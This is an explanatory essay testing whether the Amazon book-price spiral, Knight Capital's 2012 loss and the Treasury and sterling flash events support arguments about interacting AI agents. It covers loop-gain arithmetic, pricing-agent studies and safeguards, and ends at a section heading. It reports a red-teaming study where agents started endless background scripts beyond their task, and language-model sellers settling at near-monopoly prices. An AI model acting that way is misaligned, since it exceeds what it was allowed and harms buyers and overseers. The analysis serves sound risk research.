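# Amazon 2011, Knight Capital 2012, US Treasuries 2014 and Sterling 2016 as Precedents for Failures Among Interacting AI Agents

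## What the four incidents are and what they are cited to show

Automated pricing and trading systems have several times produced results nobody wanted before anyone intervened. Writers on the risks of AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, treat such incidents as precedents. They reason that if simple programs could get out of control when they interacted, more capable ones could too. Their usual example is the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010. Four other incidents, from 2011 to 2016, are of the same kind, or at least appear to be.

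In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs that each based its price on the other's, which drove the price of a new copy of an out-of-print biology text to $23,698,655.93. The price peaked on 18 April, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). The biologist Michael Eisen recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) that used copies started at $35.54 when a member of his laboratory came across the listing.

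On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US trading firm, put new order-routing code on seven of its eight servers, and a long-unused function started running again on the eighth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in about 45 minutes the firm made more than four million trades and lost over $460 million.

On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds (Treasuries) fell by about 0.16 percentage points and rebounded, all within twelve minutes. No news during that time could explain a move of that size.

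Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound lost about 9 percent against the dollar and recovered much of the loss within minutes. *Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024) puts the fall at 6 percent and reports that analysts attributed it to algorithmic trading.

### Some market vocabulary

Three of the four incidents took place on financial markets. A trading venue keeps an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Suppose the book for a share holds offers to buy 500 shares at $10.00, 500 at $9.99 and 500 at $9.98. Selling 1,000 shares at once uses up the two highest offers and leaves $9.98 as the best. Market depth is the quantity of shares in the order book near the current price. If the book had held offers for only 50 shares at each one-cent step, the same sale would have used up twenty price levels and left the best offer at $9.80.

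Liquidity is the ease of trading without moving the price much. It can disappear even when nobody trades, because people and programs can cancel their offers to buy or sell. Much of it comes from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell. Some are bank-dealers, banks that make markets for clients and trade with other dealers. Others are principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, mostly using fast automated strategies. A market maker that suddenly faces heavy one-way selling has good reason to withdraw its offers, which leaves fewer offers for everyone else to trade against.

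A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, so it adds selling when the price is already falling. A circuit breaker automatically pauses activity when a price or quantity crosses a set limit. Bond traders follow a bond's yield, which is the annual return it offers at its current price. The yield falls when the price rises. Traders measure yields in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, and the Treasury move of 2014 was about 16 basis points. That move and the pound's fall were both flash events, which are large price moves that happen within seconds or minutes, mostly reverse, and have no matching news.

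### Feedback loops, malfunctions and common shocks

Coupled agents are decision-making systems whose outputs change one another's inputs. A price that all of them read is enough to couple them, even if they have no way to communicate directly. Coupling can create a feedback loop, in which a system's action changes its own later inputs through the reactions of other systems.

Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, describe a collision at a dinner party. The host came from a culture in which a guest's plate should never be empty, and the guest from one in which it is rude to leave food. Both behaved well by their own rules, so the guest kept eating and the host kept bringing more until one of the paper's authors explained each of them to the other.

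The effect of a loop depends on its gain, *g*, the factor by which each trip round the loop multiplies a change. A disturbance of size *x* has size *x·gⁿ* after *n* trips. With a gain of 1.1 it is almost eleven times as large after 25 trips, and with a gain of 0.5 it has shrunk to about a thousandth after ten. A loop with a gain just below 1 dies out by itself but can still do a lot of damage first, because the changes add up. If every trip adds its share to a price move, the whole move comes to *x*/(1 − *g*), which is twice the original shock at a gain of 0.5 and ten times at 0.9.

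A malfunction is a failure in which one system does something its builders did not intend, regardless of what other systems do. For example, a garden sprinkler with a jammed timer will flood the lawn whether or not the neighbours are watering theirs.

A common shock is an outside event to which many systems react alike without reacting to one another. For example, British electricity demand jumps when a popular television programme ends and households across the country separately put the kettle on. Chiodo and Müller use this example too, and also imagine electricity companies that each work out separately that two in the morning is the best time to switch on their customers' appliances. They count the resulting surge as a collision between algorithms, but under the definitions used here it is a common shock. It would become a feedback loop only if the surge changed a price or signal that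 the appliances then acted on.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) makes similar distinctions among past failures in automated markets. It describes the 2010 crash as a cascade in which participants amplified a shock even though they responded correctly to what they saw, and Knight as "a robustness failure with no attacker". Its example of many systems reacting to one signal is a false report from a hijacked news account in April 2013, which erased $136 billion of market value in minutes because automated traders acted on the headline before anyone checked it. Such cases can turn into feedback loops, because selling on a headline lowers the price and other programs sell in response to the lower price.

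### The argument from precedent

Put as a chain of reasoning, the use that AI writers make of these incidents runs as follows.

1. The incident came from the interaction of several automated systems.
2. Each system did roughly what its builders meant it to do.
3. AI agents will be coupled in a similar way, and will act too fast for people to step in.
4. So tests of one agent at a time will miss failures of this kind.

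The conclusion depends on both claims about the past. If one faulty system caused the incident, a good enough test of that system alone could have found the fault. If a common shock caused it, a tester could expose a single agent to the shock and multiply its reaction by the number of agents in use. In a feedback loop among sound systems, the dangerous inputs are other agents' replies to an agent's own outputs, and nobody sees those replies until the agents interact or someone simulates the interaction.

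Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) uses the flash crash as a model for a cascade among millions or billions of agents, "each doing exactly what it's meant to". Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues write in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that "Individually safe agents can compose into unsafe systems". An essay from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, argues that tests miss this because most safety evaluations happen inside a single laboratory, and no framework requires or enables laboratories to test their agents with one another.

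The forecast about AI agents is the least settled part. Chiodo and Müller illustrate the effect of speed by calculating that if the Amazon booksellers' programs had repriced ten times a second instead of once a day, the price of a $20 book would have passed $2 million in under five seconds. In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) thinks it unrealistic to rely on humans to check everything agents do, but she says that trading firms for now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Small investors may be adopting trading agents faster. Wang and Saxena cite the retail broker Robinhood, which had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026.

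Outside finance, the coupling is still largely a prediction. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes buying agents that all move to the cheapest supplier, which then raises its price and sends them all to the next. Bank runs and flash crashes are older examples of such loops. According to the paper, the new element is the speed and scale the loops could reach outside high-frequency trading.

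### The test

Most cases can be sorted by asking whether the incident would have happened if the other systems had not reacted. The dinner would have ended with one clean plate if the host had stayed seated, so what happened there depended on a reaction. The jammed sprinkler would have flooded the lawn anyway. The surge from the kettles would also have happened, because no household was responding to another.

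"Not reacted" has to mean that the others carried on as before, because the disappearance of every other trader would cause a different kind of failure. The answer can also be a matter of degree, when an outside shock starts a fall and other traders' reactions deepen it.

Wang and Saxena could run something close to this test because their market was simulated. They recorded how several large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, traded a single shareholding, then filled the market with agents that decided in the same way. Without these agents, an outside shock about the size of the one in 2010 lowered the price by 9.2 percent. With 400 agents based on a model that sold when prices fell, the same shock lowered it by 17.3 percent. So a little over half of the larger fall would have happened without the agents, and their reactions to the price caused the rest.

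When the researchers mixed three models, one of which did not sell when prices were falling, the price fell 12.8 percent. This result lends some support to the economist Tyler Cowen's view, cited by Frazier, that a growing variety of models may make a crash less likely. It also shows how much premise 3 depends on which agents people deploy.

The four real incidents cannot be rerun, so the answer has to come from reconstructed orders and prices, and it will be more certain for some incidents than for others.

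### Who argues from which incident

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the fullest theoretical treatment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They list "destabilising dynamics" among seven factors that can make groups of AI agents fail. They treat such a group as a dynamical system, a set of quantities that change over time according to rules. These quantities include the agents' actions and the state of their surroundings. If the agents learn, their strategies change too, so instability can arise in more ways. The problems they list include feedback loops, cycles, chaos and abrupt shifts in the behaviour of the whole group. They also note that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation.

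Their historical evidence is thinner than their theory. They present the 2010 crash as a case study, but note that more recent studies found that high-speed algorithms contributed to it without causing it. They mention the Amazon book in a footnote to a passage on collusion, as an "amusing and fortunately harmless" example. They acknowledge that research on such dynamics has so far dealt mainly with small, abstract games and simple AI systems.

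Chiodo and Müller, who call theirs an early concept paper, focus more on systems that interact without their owners knowing it. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. They cite three incidents, the Amazon book, the 2010 crash and Knight. Knight is a poor example of such interactions because, by their own description, the algorithms involved came from within one organisation, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission faulted the firm's own safeguards when it announced its charges (SEC (2013)). Knight does support their point about speed, since 45 minutes was too short for the people there to contain the loss.

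The argument is older than the current generation of AI agents. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, used the Amazon book to show that runaway dynamics are possible "even in the simplest cases". He classified it as "accidental steering", in which several agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate. This is a little odd, because in the model to which he attaches the example, each agent adjusts its own variable without seeing the others', and harm follows when the sum crosses a threshold, as when separate fishing fleets exhaust a shared stock. The booksellers' programs did see each other's prices, and the runaway happened because they reacted to them.

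Manheim judged the failures up to then "minimally disruptive" and expected more sophisticated agents to cause worse ones. A later review, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), classifies his scenarios as abstract and notes that he did not evaluate their effect on whole systems.

Most other writers cite only the 2010 flash crash. For example, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adopts the term "algorithmic collision" and applies it only to that crash.

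| Source | Incidents it draws on |
|---|---|
| Manheim | Amazon |
| Hammond and colleagues | 2010 crash, Amazon |
| Chiodo and Müller | 2010 crash, Amazon, Knight |
| Wang and Saxena | 2010 crash, Knight |
| Frazier | 2010 crash, sterling |
| SIPRI | 2010 crash |
| *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* | 2010 crash |
| *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* | 2010 crash |

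Only Frazier uses the pound's fall, citing it as confirmation that algorithms are prone to "high-speed selling spirals" and relying largely on analysts who blamed them at the time. None of these works bases its argument on the Treasury swing. This is odd, because two market-wide events with no single faulty trader would seem to support an argument about sound systems failing together better than a botched software update at one firm does.

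## The two Amazon booksellers whose prices drove each other up

### What Eisen recorded

The book was Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly* (1992), which fruit-fly biologists still consult. When a member of Eisen's laboratory looked for a spare copy, Amazon listed 15 used copies and two new ones. The new copies were from two established sellers, profnath and bordeebook. Profnath was asking $1,730,045.91. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives bordeebook's price that day as $2,198,177.95.

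Eisen at first thought it was a joke. When he reloaded the page the next day, both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million and were within $5,000 of each other. By the end of the day, bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57, which was 1.270589 times profnath's price, the same ratio as on the first day. He kept watching and worked out how each seller set its price. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

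The pattern held for the next week, and bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. Eisen supposed that somebody had finally noticed. Bordeebook's price was still 1.2706 times profnath's, so its program apparently had not changed.

Eisen could only guess at the sellers' reasons. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Bordeebook's rule is harder to explain, since a seller who always charges more should expect few sales. Eisen's preferred explanation was that bordeebook did not own the book. On this account, it would have to buy profnath's copy to fill an order, so it charged enough to cover the purchase and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. This is plausible, but it is conjecture, because his post cites nothing from either seller.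 The arithmetic of the price rise is the same whatever their reasons were.

### Why the price rose

One full cycle consists of one repricing by each seller, and it multiplies the price by the product of the two rules:

*g* = 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

This product, about 1.2684, is the loop gain. After *n* cycles, a starting price *P₀* becomes *P₀* × 1.2684ⁿ, so the price doubles about every 2.9 cycles. Applied to bordeebook's first recorded price, the formula reproduces the later ones almost exactly if the product is left unrounded.

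| Cycles | Calculated price | Recorded price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | $2,198,177.95 |
| 1 | $2,788,233 | "nearly $2.8 million" |
| 2 | $3,536,675 | $3,536,675.57 |
| 10 | $23,698,697 | $23,698,655.93 |

Ten cycles at one a day also fit the reported dates. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) quotes a CNN report that Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April.

Nobody recorded the starting price. If it was near $135, where bordeebook's price landed after the reset, reaching the peak took about 51 cycles, so the two programs had probably been raising each other's prices since late February. According to *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), Lawrence hoped that the price would reach "a billion", which would have taken about 16 more days.

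Against a rival that undercuts by 0.17 percent, any mark-up above about 0.17 percent makes the product of the two sellers' price multipliers greater than 1, and the price then grows without limit. The size of bordeebook's mark-up affected only how fast the price grew. A product of exactly 1 leaves the price where it started, and a product below 1 makes it fall. If two sellers each set their price 5 percent below the other's, the product is 0.9025, and a $100 book costs less than a dollar after 45 cycles.

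A limit in either program would have stopped the climb. If bordeebook's program had capped its price at $200, the price would have risen from $134.97 to $171.20, then reached the cap on the second cycle. Profnath's price would have settled at $199.66, and neither price would have changed after that. A floor stops a downward run in the same way. Either limit keeps the price finite, though it may still be a poor price.

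### How much the case can support

Under the test of holding the other system still, if bordeebook's price is fixed at $134.97, profnath's program moves to $134.74 and stays there. If profnath's price is fixed at $106.23 instead, bordeebook's program stays at $134.97. Neither price keeps rising when the other is fixed, so this is a clear case of interaction, and the rules are simple enough to leave little room for another explanation.

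The case supports the wider argument less well on two other points, speed and testing. The loop ran once a day, and either seller could have stopped it on any morning for weeks. They failed because they weren't looking, not because they had no time to act. A tester with only one of the programs could not have learned that the product of the two rules exceeded 1, but could have fed it a rival price of $1 million and watched it post a price of about $1 million in return. That would have shown that the program needed a check on its prices. Eisen made much the same complaint when he wrote that the algorithms lacked a "built-in sanity check".

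The harm was also very small. Nobody reported a sale at these prices, and a buyer could have bought a used copy for about $35. The evidence is one observer's record of listed prices over about ten days. It is good evidence of its kind because the numbers match the two rules to five or six digits, but it can't be used to estimate how often such spirals happened. Eisen thought it unlikely that he had found the only one.

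The later AI Incident Database entry, *Amazon Algorithmic Pricing Allegedly Hiked up Price of Reference Book to Millions* (entry 528), lists Amazon as the developer and deployer of the system, although Eisen attributed the rules to the two sellers. It also dates the incident to April 2023, although both of its reports are from 2011. Its machine-assigned label, "lack of capability or robustness", suits a faulty program better than two programs that worked as designed, so anyone who counts interaction failures from the database's labels would miss this one.

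### Pricing rules that have limits

Programs like these are still common, but commercial ones now often come with minimum and maximum prices. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, studied the algorithms people build with such tools. They recruited participants online and analysed 483 pairs. Each participant designed a pricing algorithm on a dashboard modelled on commercial ones, and the pair's two algorithms then competed for 50 periods. Each pair competed five times, and participants could change their algorithms between rounds.

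Prices were whole numbers from 2 to 10, costs were zero, and the cheaper seller made the only sale in each period. The sellers took turns changing their prices. Each algorithm had a starting price, one rule for when the seller had the sale, another for when it did not, and instructions for what to do at the price floor or ceiling. A participant could set a price a fixed amount above the rival's, much as bordeebook set its price a fixed percentage above its rival's. But no price could pass 10, so the experiment shows how coupled rules behave when prices are capped and could not have produced a runaway increase.

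They mostly kept prices above the competitive level of 2. With the plain dashboard the average was 3.43. The researchers then varied the help that participants received:

- Access to a chatbot adviser that recommended no particular strategy made no significant difference.
- A written warning against price wars raised the average to about 4.1. Adding a chatbot that gave the same advice, or a menu of three ready-made algorithms, did not raise it significantly further.
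- A one-click button for a "tit-for-tat" algorithm, which matches the rival's price, together with advice to start at 10, raised it to about 5.3.

Starting prices explained much of the difference between these groups. The bookseller arithmetic suggests that this is because two programs that copy each other have a gain of 1 and stay at the price where they begin, so advice to begin high has a lasting effect. The undercutters drove the price down to the floor. Some algorithms were set to jump back to 10 at that point, which produced a repeating cycle. Participants seldom built a cycling algorithm themselves, but about 30 percent of the algorithms in the menu group cycled.

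Hillenbrand and colleagues also had language models design the rules. Llama 3.3, an older model, produced lower prices than people who used the plain dashboard. GLM-5 with reasoning turned on produced the highest prices of any group, including the human ones. Most of the models settled on tit-for-tat with a high starting price. Pairs drawn from all the model configurations averaged 3.55, about the same as people. Pairs in which both sides used reasoning models averaged 5.20, but there were only 15 of them.

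*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* reports that, in e-commerce data, firms that started using repricing tools cut their prices by about 17 percent. Software companies then developed strategies that regularly raise prices in the hope that competitors will follow. Prices can therefore rise together because a seller paid for software meant to make that happen.

### Agents that learn their prices

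The booksellers' programs followed fixed rules, whereas a learning agent changes its rules based on its profits and may react to a rival differently next month than it does today. This makes the outcome much harder to calculate. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, conclude that there is no comprehensive theory of when such agents will settle at a competitive price, settle at a higher one, cycle or become chaotic.

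Stable high prices are the best-documented result. Most of the experiments use Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each price will earn in each situation. In a standard simulated market with two sellers, Q-learning agents that did not communicate typically captured about 70 percent of the extra profit a monopoly would bring. This took around a million periods, or decades if prices changed hourly. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a newer learning method to cut this to about 50,000 periods, or six years. In 36 percent of the simulations, each agent had learned to punish price cuts heavily enough to make a one-period cut unprofitable.

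Sellers' prices can end up above the competitive level even if the sellers don't punish one another. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), this happens to sellers who estimate demand from their own past prices and sales without accounting for their rivals.

Whether pricing agents reach high prices depends partly on how they learn. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove that two agents will almost always price close to the competitive level if both learn to drop any price that has nearly always earned less than some alternative. Q-learning falls outside this class because it can accept a loss now for a gain later. They also prove that some other learners, which do as well over time as the best fixed price would have done, can reach arbitrarily high prices together. This proof assumes that buyers must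 buy from one of the two sellers. In 2011 buyers had 15 used copies to choose from, but neither bookseller's rule took sales into account.

Language models are probably the closest to the agents that people writing about AI have in mind. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four of them at a time into a simulated market for 200 rounds and told each to maximise its long-run profit. The models were the cheapest from four providers, with reasoning turned down or off, so the results may not hold for stronger ones. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

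In markets with four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, prices settled in 19 of 20 runs, mostly at levels that gave near-monopoly profits. With four copies of GPT-5 nano, prices never settled. In 14 of 20 runs the price drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so high that many buyers left and the sellers earned less than they would have at the monopoly price. In two runs it fell below cost. The agents' written plans included a rule to stay near the others' prices and adjust if the gap grew too large, but no profit calculation.

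This is the closest modern parallel to the Amazon case, although prices drifted rather than climbing exponentially. When agents mainly follow one another, nothing keeps the price stable. Two copies of GPT-5 nano among the four sellers were enough to keep most markets from settling, a problem that would not have appeared in any of the single-agent tests.

There is less evidence of cycles and chaos in pricing. Q-learning agents cycle in congestion games, where each agent's choice of route slows the others. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) suggests that they would also cycle in price competition, but leaves the question open. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) studies programs that bid for advertising space. Their bids can converge, cycle or become chaotic. Chaos appears when the learning rate (the size of the adjustment after each round) is large enough,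 and it lowers average revenue.

The most useful evidence from real markets comes from German petrol stations. Bichler and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues, who found that margins rose 28 percent in places with two competing stations once both had adopted pricing software. Frick notes that adoption by only one station made no significant difference. This comparison is about as close as field data come to the test used here, and it suggests that interaction caused the increase, although margins settled at a higher level instead of continuing to climb.

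### Two language-model agents talking to each other

A loop between agents doesn't have to involve prices. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines, then invited twenty researchers to try to break the agents. Two agents seemed to have fallen into an endless exchange, and their owner panicked and took one down. But a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep them going.

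The researchers then tried to produce a loop on purpose by telling two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. Neither version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) documents an endless loop, and the two conflict on what happened. The web version, which links to the raw logs, reports that the exchange lasted about an hour and that the agents stopped it themselves. The paper version reports that it lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and that the owner intervened.

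In the terms used for the booksellers, the gain was 1, because the instruction called for one reply to each message. The exchange could continue, but nothing in the instruction would make it grow. However, both agents started background processes with no stopping condition. During the exchange, Flux scheduled a recurring job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. In an earlier attempt, a researcher asked Ash to keep a file up to date and watch it for staleness. Ash started two scripts that would run forever and announced that the setup was complete.

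## Knight Capital, a fault in one firm's system

### How one server came to run old code

Knight Capital traded shares for itself and for its customers, and in 2011 and 2012 it accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The fullest account of its failure is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the case without Knight admitting or denying the findings.

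The fault was in an automated order router named SMARS. The router took each customer order (the "parent"), split it into smaller "child" orders and sent those to trading venues. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg also sent child orders, and it stopped when a counter of shares traded reached the size of the parent order.

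In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. Knight did not retest Power Peg afterwards. Power Peg could no longer stop by itself, but this did no harm as long as nothing started it.

The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote code to take part. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. An order flagged "yes" would therefore start the new function on a server with the new code, but Power Peg on a server without it. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody else checked the work because no written procedure required it.

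On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. Over about 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. That is roughly 19,000 trades per customer order and 1,500 trades a second.

### $440 million or $460 million

After 45 minutes Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In 74 others it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. Its final loss depended on the prices it got when it traded out of these positions, so it is inaccurate to say, as is often done, that the firm lost its money in 45 minutes.

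Sources cite two figures for the loss, both from the firm. On 2 August, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that it had traded out of the whole position at a pre-tax loss of "approximately $440 million". In its October quarterly results, the firm raised its figure for the trading loss to $457.6 million and added $3.5 million in professional fees, for a total of $461.1 million. The SEC's figure of "more than $460 million" matches this later total.

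The loss nearly put the company out of business. On 6 August, Knight raised $400 million by issuing preferred shares that the buyers could convert into ordinary shares at $1.50 each, below the market price. It merged with another trading firm, GETCO, the following July.

### Why nothing stopped the orders

Knight had almost an hour and a half of warning. At 8:01 that morning, an internal system began sending staff e-mails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Other orders, meant for pre-market trading, triggered these e-mails. The system sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and the recipients generally did not read them.

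The router had no check that compared the orders going out with the orders coming in. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not send this information to the router. Knight also had a control that limited how far an order's price could be from the market, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the opening, as these 212 had.

The unwanted trades collected in an internal account with a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected this limit to any system that could block orders. The final positions were more than 3,000 times the limit. If they grew at a steady rate, they increased by about $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit would have stopped the router in about one second.

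Senior staff saw positions building up in the account soon after the market opened. Their monitoring tool recorded trades only after they had happened, did not display the limits and fell behind when volume was high. The account also held positions from several sources, so the staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency, and its technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still held Power Peg, so new orders carrying the flag now started it there too.

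The SEC charged Knight under its market access rule, adopted in 2010, which requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. It was the first case under the rule, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty. In its compliance review, Knight had listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

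An earlier error could have prompted Knight to ask that question. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not check whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### Whether anyone else had to react

Knight's router would have sent the same flood of orders even if all the other traders had ignored what Knight was doing, because Power Peg did not respond to other traders. The failure was therefore a malfunction by the test used for the Amazon booksellers.

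The failure came from missing feedback. In the original design, each completed trade brought Power Peg closer to stopping. Knight cut that connection when it moved the counter, so Power Peg kept sending orders after it should have stopped. In the booksellers' case, feedback was present and drove prices up, because each program raised its price in response to the other's.

Knight is therefore weak evidence that testing one system at a time will miss the danger. A tester could have set the flag, sent Power Peg an order for 100 shares in a simulated market and checked whether it stopped at 100. The SEC concluded that retesting in 2005 could have revealed the fault, and that a simple second check of the installation in 2012 could have prevented the incident.

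Knight's failure was also an interaction failure, in the sense that it arose between several programs inside the firm. One program had information that another lacked, and the same flag had different effects on different servers. But Knight owned all the programs and could have tested them together. The argument about AI agents is mostly about systems with different owners, which nobody is in a position to test together.

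### The effect on other traders

The better reason to cite Knight is that the damage spread beyond the firm. In 75 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20 percent of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent. In 37 of these, the price moved by more than 10 percent and Knight accounted for over half the volume. Some traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

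Most of those trades stood. The Trade, a financial news outlet, reported that the exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in six.

The Knight case shows that one faulty system can harm others through a price they all use. Some other automated traders may have followed the price and made its moves worse, while others may have traded against it. The SEC gave only Knight's share of the volume, which is not enough to separate these two effects.

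*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a similar pattern among AI agents working on a common task, in which one agent makes an error and the next accepts it as valid input. The paper cites a study by Barrak of a chain made up of a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. If that holds more widely, the reliability of each agent matters a great deal even when failures spread from one agent to another.

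### Two recent uses of the case

Wang and Saxena are not consistent in how they classify Knight. In their history of market failures, they keep it apart from the 2010 crash, but in a table comparing computer worms with market cascades, they use Knight's 45 minutes as an example of how fast a cascade moves.

They also look for modern equivalents of Power Peg in the published code of seven trading agents. One agent, ContestTrade, includes a contest mechanism that its main program never calls. In another, FinMem, the developers disabled the branch that makes the agent avoid risk. The comparison with Power Peg is loose, because Power Peg ran when it should not have, while these features do not run when a reader of the papers would expect them to. FinMem's disabled branch is more like Knight's $2 million limit, a safeguard that existed but could not take effect.

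Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, try to get a number out of the incident. They split the expected loss from an automated system into three factors:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

Here P(F) is the probability of a failure, P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average loss when harm occurs. The formula is sound under their assumptions, and it usefully separates the chance of a fault from the chance that the fault results in an action. For Knight, they enter a loss of $440 million, set P(H | F, A) to 0.9, and use an "estimated maximum exposure" of $500 million for E[S | H]. Solving for P(F) gives about 0.98, which they describe as near-certain failure per deployment.

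This figure is unsound because it treats the loss from a single known disaster as an expected loss, which is an average over many deployments, including all those where nothing went wrong. By the same method, someone whose $20,000 car had been stolen could conclude that theft was almost certain. A failure rate of 0.98 would also mean that Knight had about one chance in 2,500 of getting through two software releases in a row without a failure.

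The inputs are also a problem. The paper gives no basis for the $500 million, which is a maximum loss, although the formula calls for an average. The 0.9 is the paper's rating of how automated Knight was, reused as a probability, even though the paper also puts that probability near 1. Small changes to these choices change the answer greatly, sometimes producing a probability below 0 or above 1.

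| Loss entered | Chance that a failure does harm | Size of loss assumed | Resulting P(F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $440 million | 0.9 | $500 million | 0.98 |
| $460 million | 0.9 | $500 million | 1.02 |
| $440 million | 1 | $500 million | 0.88 |
| $440 million | 0.9 | $440 million | 1.11 |
| $440 million | 0.9 | $1 billion | 0.49 |

Srivastava and Sah call the case illustrative. They acknowledge that a real estimate would need more than 500 incidents and the number of deployments those incidents came from. But they repeat the 0.98 in their conclusion and use it to argue about how Knight should have spent its budget.

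Their estimate of what better oversight would have saved depends on the same failure probability. They calculate that a halt within five minutes, with human approval for unusual orders, would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million. A simpler calculation gives a similar answer without that probability: if the loss grew in proportion to the time the router ran, stopping it after five minutes instead of 45 would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

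### Lessons for deploying AI agents

The clearest lesson is that a limit has to be able to block an action before it happens. Many current trading agents lack such limits. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined 26 systems that let language models trade options, contracts that give their holder the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. It found that 17 could trade without a mandatory human step and 13 could reach an unlimited loss. For example, a system could sell someone the right to buy shares it does not own, and the price of those shares could rise without limit before it has to deliver them.

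Human approval alone does not solve this, because it does not limit how much an approved order can lose. Two of the brokers' products require the customer to approve every order, and both still allow unlimited losses.

Limits of this kind can also help when the trouble comes from interaction between agents rather than a fault in one system. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the language model eliminated both the crashes caused by a fake headline and the extra fall caused by agents selling into a declining market. Each agent's owner could apply such limits without knowing what the other agents would do.

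Firms also need to remove code they no longer use. Power Peg remained on the servers for nine years after Knight stopped using it, and two changes that each looked harmless made it dangerous. An agent that keeps access to a tool it no longer needs carries a similar risk. Old code also makes it risky to return to an earlier version when something goes wrong, because that version may no longer be safe to run. Knight's staff spread the fault by returning to the earlier version on seven servers.

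Finally, someone has to know in advance when to disconnect the system. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on this. Without it, they had to decide during the emergency whether to shut down a router that normally carried about 1 percent of all trading in listed US shares. An automatic rule can act sooner if it does not have to wait for the agent to reason. Wang and Saxena report that TradingAgents, a widely used academic design, takes more than 240 seconds to make one decision, which is long enough for about 350,000 trades at Knight's average rate.

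## The Treasury and sterling price swings, with no single faulty trader

### How offers disappear

Knight's router would have sent its orders whatever other traders did. In the Treasury swing of 2014 and the pound's fall in 2016, other traders' reactions seem to have mattered much more, and neither official inquiry found a trader whose mistake explained the price movement.

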